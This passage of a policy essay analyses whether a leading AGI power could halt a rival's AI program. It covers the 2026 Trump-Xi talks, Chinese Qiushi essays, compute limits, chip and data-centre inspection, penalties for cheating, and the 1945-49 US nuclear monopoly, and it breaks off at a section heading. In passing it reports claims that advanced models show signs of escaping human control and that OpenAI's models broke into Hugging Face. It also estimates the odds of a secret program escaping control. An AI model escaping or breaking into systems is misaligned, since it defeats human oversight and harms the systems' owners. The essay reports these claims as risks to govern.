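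The name of the dialogue is misleading. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". This new name for AI in general doesn't show that they expect machines far better than humans at nearly everything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The phrase doesn't commit China to any particular limit, since a government can keep building more powerful AI and say that it is under control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how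 the two leaders' positions differed that day.

The next day, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted by jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If the agreement held, it would at least prevent either government from making a threat believable by letting a machine carry it out.

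Neither leader publicly demanded or offered a halt at these meetings. They discussed how to manage AI that both countries would keep developing.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that went further in describing the danger. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published under the name 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of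 policy.

The essay lends some support to Drexler's approach, because a government that already accepts the danger doesn't need the United States to persuade it. But Chinese officials don't all talk this way. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that in September, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI could destroy humanity, China dismissed them as "fearmongering". Beijing seemed more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart.

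Accepting the danger also hasn't led Chinese writers to favor stopping. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI's possible loss of control?") (钟言, 2026), a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, argued that the answer was by no means to refuse to develop or use AI. It appeared after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The November essay doesn't call for a slowdown either. Chinese companies are planning the kind of AI that could set off an intelligence explosion. jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training."

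The same *Qiushi* essay shows how a promise from an American-led coalition might sound in Beijing. 青原 accused certain countries of imposing round after round of export controls, forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations and forcing a single set of values on others, and argued that this had eroded trust between the great powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI. Amodei's coalition closely fits that description, because it would restrict chips, admit only members that reject AI-powered repression, and operate outside the United Nations.

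China has proposed something much more modest than a halt. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance"), a 2026 essay extract on 求是网, recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust through projects that produce visible results. It also rejects any country putting its own security above that of others, as the United States would be doing if it kept its own AI program and demanded that China stop.

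## How a rival's program would be stopped and the halt checked

If the rival gives in or the leader overpowers it, someone must define exactly what the rival has to stop, and the leader must be able to check whether it has stopped. Most of the detailed work on these problems comes from researchers who want the United States and China to halt together. A leader that imposed a halt on its rival while continuing its own program would need much the same inspections but could expect much less help with them.

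### What the halt would cover

What the leader should ban depends on what it fears. In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes lists five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- AI that pursues the wrong goals or escapes control on a large scale
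- the political effects that follow

A ban on military AI might satisfy a leader worried only about weapons, but it would be hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in RAND's collection that civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. The ban would also do nothing about economic growth or loss of control. A leader who wants to address those has to stop AGI itself.

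One way to stop a rival's program is to limit the computation used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found four that set a limit, and the highest was 10²⁷ operations.

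Under a limit of this kind, inspectors mainly have to watch large collections of chips. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters unmonitored up to the power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, a cluster of that size would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The rival could keep using its existing models, which would make the halt easier to accept.

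The leader could instead ban AI that automates AI research, since it might set off an intelligence explosion. Inspectors would then have to watch how people use AI as well as how they train it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI study, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A model good enough at AI research could improve algorithms just by running, so even small clusters would matter.

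The broadest option is to ban all frontier work, including research on better algorithms. Enforcing this ban requires watching people, because some of this research needs very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that companies and academics developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and a government can keep track of that many.

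Scher lists 28 ways to check a research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and AI systems that review a company's code. Scher roughly guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That seems plausible where the researchers' government wants the ban to work, but a government that had halted only under threat might pay them to continue in secret.

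Scher and colleagues would combine the compute limit with restrictions on research, because better algorithms would otherwise let people do more with the same chips. Restricting research alone would still let companies build more capable models by using more chips.

### Five ways to stop a program

CNAS proposes an American exercise covering measures from espionage and cyber operations to strikes on data centers. Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China for discussing AGI, and a better way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. If China gets AGI first, Stokes thinks the United States should be ready to steal or reverse engineer it.

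Any intervention would be hard to time. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both the United States and China are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. But these phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders can't see it arrive. An American president might then have to order an intervention without knowing which phase China was in.

The main ways of stopping a program leave very different things behind:

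| Means | What it removes | What survives | How fast the program could recover | What the leader must keep doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Future imports | Chips already in the country, models, people, domestic factories | It never fully stops | Keep suppliers on its side and catch smugglers |
| Cyber operations | Working time, perhaps some equipment | Nearly everything | Days to months | Find a new way in after each repair |
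| Strikes on data centers | Buildings and the chips inside them | Copied models, people, chips elsewhere | Months with spare chips and buildings, years without | Watch for rebuilding and strike again |
| Blockade | Most imports by sea | Everything already in the country | Imports resume when the blockade ends | Sustain a military operation that could start a war |
| Inspected shutdown | Use of the declared chips | Models, people, hidden chips, and the declared chips unless someone destroys them | Weeks or months if the chips remain, a decade or more if chips and factories are gone | Keep inspectors in place and respond if the rival expels them |

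The decade in the last row comes from Scher and colleagues. The other recovery times are rough judgments.

With the main suppliers' support, the leader would start with an advantage in denying chips to a rival. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. But export controls can't remove chips that have already arrived, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Denying chips would therefore slow China's program, perhaps a great deal, but wouldn't stop it.

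Strikes destroy chips, but a rival with spares could put them in other buildings. If it had to build new data centers, construction would take at least 15 months, according to figures Sytsma collected. The rival would probably also make them smaller, better protected and harder to find. The leader would then know less about the rival's program than it did before the attack.

A naval blockade would be a poor way to stop China's AI program, because chips are small and valuable enough to be brought in by air and China has land borders with 14 countries. The blockade would do more damage by causing shortages of fuel and other goods, but those would put pressure on the whole country instead of its AI program. It would also endanger trade with Taiwan, where the leader gets its chips.

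Only an inspected shutdown lets the leader see directly what remains of the rival's program, but it depends on the rival's continued consent. Suppose training an AGI takes 10²⁸ operations (an invented figure). If China stored its 2 million H100-equivalents under seal, then expelled the inspectors and got all the chips working together, it could finish the training run in about ten weeks. The leader would have to notice, decide what to do and act within that time.

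Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but still prefer to leave chips in use under inspection, because destroying them would also end the use of safe AI. Their treaty relies on good verification and on governments willing to enforce it.

### What a halt leaves behind

None of these methods reliably removes a model that the rival has already trained. According to Barnett, the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies on different machines. Even if a rival deleted every copy, it could not prove it had done so, because verifying deletion is still an unsolved problem.

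The leader therefore gains much more from a halt that begins before the rival has AGI. If the rival already has it, a ban on training comes too late, and inspectors have to check what is running on every cluster large enough to run the model. But the leader's new weapons may not be ready until the rival has AGI, as in the earlier example of a 12-month lead.

The rival would also still have its researchers and their knowledge. They would know which methods work, so they could rebuild the program faster than they first built it. Some of their knowledge would go out of date as they moved to other jobs, but they could study any new discoveries that the leader's companies published or failed to keep secret.

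Barnett wants governments to prepare for a halt before they decide whether they want one. They would then have something like an off switch, because they would know where the chips were, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and have tested ways of monitoring data centers. Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, and widespread hidden hardware difficult to reverse. Barnett recommends starting early because there may be no clear warning before it is too late.

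### Counting chips and finding data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: preventing known chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. Finding hidden chips is the hardest. Tracking new production is fairly practical because there are few chip suppliers, and known data centers are manageable because inspectors can always cut the power if other methods fail.

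Koopmanschap and Barten use data showing about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the individual data centers that Epoch AI has identified contain only 15 percent of the total.

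Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because data centers that large need large, distinctive cooling equipment. One image-recognition program found every data center above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government is hiding its chips.

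Electricity use could also reveal a hidden cluster. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s continuously draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. An electricity company could easily notice this on a separate meter, but it would be harder to notice within the electricity use of a much larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide such a cluster.

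Inspectors could visit some of these sites at random. They would not have to find the whole program, because one discovery would reveal that it existed. Suppose it needed 131 clusters of 16 chips. If inspectors visited 5,300 sites over two years, each cluster would have about a 2.3 percent chance of discovery, and the chance that all 131 escaped would be 0.977¹³¹, or about 5 percent. For this chance of success, the work depends heavily on the size of the secret training run:

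| Operations in the secret run | 16-chip clusters needed | Random inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |

The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the largest of these numbers is feasible. Parshall also describes a real search of this kind, for cannabis growers in British Columbia who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Each site used about as much electricity as a 16-chip cluster. The electricity company compared readings from different parts of its network and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

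However, the company wanted to find those growers. Parshall likewise assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data and that they find a hidden cluster whenever they visit one. A rival government running a secret program could falsify the data or warn the site. Parshall's results are therefore good evidence that a government can police its own country, but much weaker evidence that a foreign power could police an unwilling one.

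### Chips that report on themselves

Better hardware could reduce this dependence on the rival's government. Barnett proposes that new chips work only if they confirm their location. The location check would have to resist tampering by a state, and monitoring methods are not yet that reliable. Chips already in use would lack the check, and a rival that made its own chips could leave it out.

Inspectors also have to know what a chip is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a state could split a large training run among several data centers or make training look like ordinary use. Limiting the speed of connections between chips might help, because large training runs depend more on fast connections than running finished models does. But this method has many drawbacks, and developers are getting better at training across separate sites.

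*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining such technical checks with several other sources of evidence. Data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could expose an undeclared site. Inspectors could also check declared sites for hidden rooms. A state might defeat any one of these checks but would have more trouble defeating all of them.

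Inspecting secret military sites would cause the most political trouble. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite their distrust. But both were giving up weapons, and each could inspect the other. If the state leading in AI demanded inspections of a rival's program while refusing them for its own, it would be asking for much more than either superpower conceded.

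If no monitoring method satisfied the leader, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. This is easier to verify than whether running chips are used only as permitted, but it gives up the economic benefits of existing AI. In the model from the first section, it would lower *A*, the value of the rival's position after a halt. Better monitoring technology could therefore make the rival more willing to halt, as well as making cheating harder.

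### Penalties for cheating

Brundage's chapter in the RAND collection describes a series of penalties for countries that break international AI rules. Other states could begin by withholding new chips, chip design tools and cloud computing. They could remotely switch off chips they had already supplied, then impose tariffs, visa bans or a full trade embargo. In extreme cases, a coalition of states that followed the rules could threaten military action. Brundage thinks the penalties would be more believable if each had a clearly stated trigger, and would add rewards for compliance, such as early access to AI products.

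These penalties are easier to carry out than an all-or-nothing threat. The leading state might hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over a few hundred undeclared chips, but it could easily suspend a shipment. The remote switch, however, works only on chips that contain it. A country that expected the switch to be used against it would have a strong reason to make its own chips, even if they were worse.

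Brundage had in mind safety and security standards that would apply to everyone, not a halt for one country. Brundage distinguishes the military threat from a preemptive strike because the threat would enforce well-defined rules. In a one-sided halt, the rival would have had little say in those rules, so it might see little difference between the two.

Penalties also have to outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. Parshall gives a simple condition: a rational government cheats if its chance of being caught is less than

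gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 50, the government cheats unless it sees at least a 67 percent chance of being caught. If it believes that AGI will decide its future and puts the gain at 1,000, that threshold rises to 95 percent. Parshall finds that raising the detection goal from 95 to 99 percent takes about 1.4 times as many inspections, so the search may still be feasible against a more determined rival. But this estimate assumes that each inspection works as planned.

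Brundage also suggests accounting for how companies and countries use their computing power until the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", falls to an acceptable level. That level depends on how much AI a given number of chips can produce, which changes every year.

### How much hidden computing power would matter

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that put the improvement at roughly three or four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says it could be ten times or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least computation, and gives some levels more weight than others. Those weights are subjective, so 60 is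 best treated as an upper estimate. But it measures progress in reaching a known level with less computation, which is what a hidden program would be trying to do.

Suppose again that training an AGI takes 10²⁸ operations when the halt begins. A secret program willing to spend two years on the training run would need about 200,000 H100s. If it has only *n* chips and algorithms improve by a factor of *r* each year, it must wait

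log(200,000 / *n*) / log(*r*)

years before those chips are enough.

| Hidden H100s | Wait at 3 times a year | Wait at 10 times a year | Wait at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 4.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 16 | 8.6 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |

The training run would then take up to two more years. The first row corresponds to about 1 percent of China's computing power at the end of 2025, so inspectors could account for 99 percent and still miss enough to build an AGI in about four years at the slowest rate. At that rate, even cutting the hidden stock from 20,000 chips to 1,000 would delay the program by less than three years.

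Each small cluster also has to hold a full copy of the model, so limits on memory can make a large training run very inefficient. Parshall finds that under the memory limit in MIRI's treaty, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need almost 34,000 clusters of 16 chips, up from about 1,300 without the limit. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the number rises only from 13 to 15. The memory limit therefore protects much less once better algorithms make smaller runs sufficient.

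Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large training runs, and that some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. A secret program with few chips might misjudge which methods to use. The rates in the table come from years when companies could research freely, and a worldwide ban on research would presumably reduce them. But a leader that halted only its rival would let much of that research continue in its own country.

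### A halt with no obvious end

Scher and colleagues think their halt might have to last for decades. It could end after AI researchers had succeeded for years at making AI do what people intend, and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse and concentrated power. These conditions suit a halt that binds everyone. But a leader that wanted to remain the only state with AGI would have to continue the halt until it no longer feared a rival's AGI, which might never happen.

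The inspections would also become more intrusive. Scher and colleagues note that if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the largest cluster that governments can safely ignore shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to less than one after three years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

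The leader's AI might make inspectors better at finding suspicious sites and reviewing code. But the leader would have to succeed year after year. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that a secret program would escape control, the chance of at least one escape within 20 years would be 33 percent.

Stopping one rival would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. An American-led coalition that halted China's program would therefore soon have to make the same demand of other countries, including some friendly ones.

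The coalition could slow these newcomers by restricting its own research, but that would also slow the AGI program that gave it the power to demand a halt.

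## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was trying to build them. This is the closest historical test of whether the leading country can stop a rival from acquiring the same new weapon. In 1946 the American government proposed a halt to atomic weapons programs, verified by inspection, but the Soviet Union refused. Some Americans and Britons then urged the United States to issue an ultimatum or attack, but Truman's government did neither.

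### How strong the monopoly was

The American arsenal was tiny for most of this period. The official figures, which the Department of Energy released decades later, are lower than those in the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
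| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

In the spring of 1947, the United States probably had the parts for about seven bombs but had not assembled any. Very few people knew how weak the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, asked in a 1949 speech, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Secrecy may have made the arsenal look larger than it was. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow production figures that it could use to estimate the arsenal's size.

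Delivering the bombs was also difficult. A B-29 bomber could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so the first plan for war with the Soviet Union, Pincher (1946), relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. In 1947, an officer proposed that crews fly one-way missions instead (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). Until the end of 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry atomic bombs.

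When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in the summer of 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but none of them could carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade until May 1949, though he didn't shoot down the planes supplying the city. The monopoly may have helped deter him from escalating, but it didn't quickly compel him to end the blockade.

By 1949 the American war plan, Trojan, called for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, asked a committee of officers what this would achieve. In May 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, concluded that the attacks would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and could kill 2.7 million people. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the Second World War.

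The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought most Soviet citizens would probably unite against the United States, and the Red Army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Fuel shortages would weaken the army only later. Even this forecast assumed that bombers would deliver every bomb, because the chiefs were studying separately how likely that was. The chiefs accepted most of the findings, but thought that nobody could firmly predict the psychological effects.

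The plan was also designed to win a war, not to stop a weapons program. To end the program by bombing, the United States would have needed to know where the Soviet reactors and laboratories were, and to bomb them again whenever the Soviet Union rebuilt them.

### The Baruch Plan

Some of the bomb's builders doubted from the start that the United States could stay ahead. In his August 1945 *Letter to Secretary of War Henry Stimson*, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote on behalf of a panel of scientists that they could not outline a program that would assure American hegemony in atomic weapons for the coming decades. They also could not promise that hegemony would protect the country from terrible destruction.

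*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a US government committee in March 1946, accepted that the American monopoly could not last and that international control would end it sooner. It argued that inspectors could not police national atomic industries, because a plant that made fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Any country that ran its own mine or plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the material was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a monopoly.

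Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman to represent the United States, presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He told the delegates they had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto it. Without that rule, permanent members of the Security Council could have vetoed their own punishment.

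The two sides would not have given things up at the same time:

1. Countries would agree to the treaty, set up the authority and let it survey their uranium.
2. The authority would take control of mines and plants and start inspections.
3. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining secrets.

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order five days later. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

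Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its program while the United States still had its bombs. If the Americans had then found a reason not to disarm, the Soviet Union would have had neither bombs nor a program to build them. This is a severe form of the commitment problem. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calls the American side of the deal a "pinky promise." Most UN members at the time were friendly to the United States, so Moscow also had reason to fear that a majority would vote to punish it.

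The American government considered making its promise more believable by stopping bomb production at once. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) describes a secret memorandum from October 1946 in which Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Baruch's delegation, analyzed the idea. He warned that making a show of stopping and later resuming would damage international relations. The United States kept making bombs, and had exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

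Better terms might not have persuaded Stalin. He had ordered a crash program ten months before Baruch presented the American plan, and he probably wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans promised.

The Baruch Plan was more generous than Aschenbrenner's proposal for superintelligence in that the United States promised eventually to give up the weapon it was asking others not to build. Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, the leader would keep superintelligence and share only its peaceful benefits. But the benefits on offer in 1946 were speculative, since no country had a nuclear power station, and Baruch did not threaten to attack a country that refused to join. The Soviet refusal is therefore good evidence that a rival may reject a promise of later restraint, but weak evidence about how it would respond to an offer of large benefits backed by force.

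Stimson's advice in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) applies more directly to Amodei's coalition. He still hoped that the Soviet government would come to respect individual liberty, but he had concluded that the United States could not use the bomb as leverage to bring this about. He expected the Soviet Union to resent any such demand so much that it would become less likely to change. Amodei's plan of June 2026 requires members to reject AI-powered repression, which is a similar demand on China.

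### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a threat of war, which Baruch had left out. Russell believed that only a world government could prevent a nuclear war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to such a government. In a private letter of September 1945, he wrote that an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but called such a war "a thing which I should not dream of advocating."

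The next month he publicly proposed a slightly different plan, in which a group of countries led by the United States would invite the Soviet Union to join a confederation with control over major weapons. If the Soviet Union still refused after time to reflect, he argued, war would be justified, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find." In December 1947 he said the West should tell Russia that if it did not join, "we shall go to war with you." He added, "I am inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce."

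After the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, he was no longer confident and declined to predict whether the Soviet Union would give in. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He thought such a war would be worthwhile even if it ruined Western Europe for centuries, but he saw great value in waiting if the West could first become able to defend Germany and Italy.

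Russell later gave conflicting accounts of his position. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention." When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated such a war against the Soviet Union, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He explained that he had expected the Russians to give way, but that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

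Scholars disagree about how to describe Bertrand Russell's position. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly supported a conditional form of preventive war and thought the condition would probably make fighting unnecessary. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, thinks even this description overstates Russell's support for war, because he wanted to use the threat of war to prevent one. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war.

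In Schelling's terms, Russell's public proposal was compellence. It combined a demand and a threat with some assurance, since the Soviet Union could have stayed socialist if it complied. It is the closest precedent for an ultimatum from a state with AGI. Russell saw that the proposal depended on the Soviet Union giving in, and within three years he no longer expected it to.

### Von Neumann and the military

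Von Neumann attached no condition to bombing the Soviet Union in his famous remark: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He went on to urge an earlier hour as well. Blitz traces the quotation to a February 1957 article in *Life*, published just after von Neumann's death. *Life* dated the remark to 1950, when the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb. The remark is good evidence that he favored a preventive attack, but not that he had a plan to preserve the monopoly while it lasted.

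Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, came closer to such a plan. In January 1946 he wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside a firm alliance make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any such country that tried. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, says that Winston Churchill, then out of office, and the air force generals Curtis LeMay and Lauris Norstad also made such arguments at times.

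Gentile found others in the armed forces who favored striking first. Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated preventive nuclear war in a classified 1948 memorandum. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's bombers before they took off was a form of defense. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated the Bikini tests urged the government to reconsider what counted as aggression, since striking first would be "the only generally effective means of defense." The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the proposal and marked the relevant paragraphs for his attention.

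These officers did not make official policy. Perkins writes that Pentagon plans such as Trojan included surprise attacks, but Harmon's committee described Trojan as a plan for a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States.

Most of the public calls for war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." Soon afterwards Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

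### Why Truman's government held back

Truman rejected preventive war in his memoirs, writing, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Historians have suggested several other reasons why his government never used the monopoly to make the Soviet Union stop its bomb program, and the Office of Net Assessment study finds most of them incomplete.

The United States had few bombs, but it could have made more. According to the Department of Energy, it built four in 1947, 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. Its army was also weak, because it had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million by mid-1947. The Red Army, meanwhile, could threaten Western Europe. But the United States had chosen to demobilize, and a government determined to preserve its monopoly could have kept a larger army and built bombs sooner.

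American officials also thought they had more time. Many scientists underestimated how quickly Soviet research and espionage could produce a bomb. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Such estimates may explain why nobody hurried, but according to the study, even a danger ten years away would normally deserve serious thought.

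According to the study, moral aversion was the most important reason. Americans saw themselves as people who fought only when attacked, and Pearl Harbor had strengthened that view. NSC-68, the April 1950 policy paper that set out American strategy, warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive." It also questioned whether victory would settle the conflict with communism, and predicted that many people, especially in Western Europe, would not think the war was just.

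NSC-68 suggests that a shortage of bombs was not the main reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The US government still rejected preventive war in 1950, when it had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had only a handful. However, the Red Army still threatened Europe, so victory would not have been easy, and moral objections may not have been decisive on their own.

This is the history behind Branwen's challenge in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. The model from the first section shows how the monopoly may have looked from Moscow. Suppose *V* was 100 and *s* was 0.5, and Stalin saw a 50 percent chance that the Americans would detect his program in time (*d*), a 5 percent chance that they would attack if they detected it (*p*), and other losses of 200 from an attack (*L*). He would halt only if *A* exceeded 94. If the Americans built enough bombs to inflict losses of 1,000, the threshold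 would still be 74. If they kept the smaller arsenal but convinced him that detection would bring a 50 percent chance of attack, the threshold would fall to 38.

### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet bomb project began before Hiroshima, but it was small. Stalin had put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of it in 1943, and spies in Britain and the United States supplied much of what Kurchatov knew. In June 1945 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

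Hiroshima made the Soviet bomb project a national priority. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the attack, Stalin created a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, with broad power to take people and materials from the rest of the economy. In public Stalin pretended to be unimpressed by the bomb, but according to the Office of Net Assessment study, he was very afraid of it and told his scientists and spies to spare no effort.

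A shortage of uranium probably delayed the Soviet project more than a lack of ideas did. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in occupied Germany, and prisoners worked in the mines and built the plants. Kurchatov's first reactor started in December 1946, and the first reactor to produce plutonium for bombs started in June 1948. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

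Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Better American security would therefore only have delayed the end of the monopoly. Once the world knew that a bomb could work, a large state with good physicists could build one even when its economy was in ruins.

Stalin also didn't become more accommodating elsewhere, since the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade happened during the monopoly. But the United States never threatened to attack unless he stopped his bomb program, so nobody knows whether he would have obeyed. The history is therefore much better evidence about what a state will do with a monopoly than about whether a rival will resist an ultimatum.

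### How far the analogy holds

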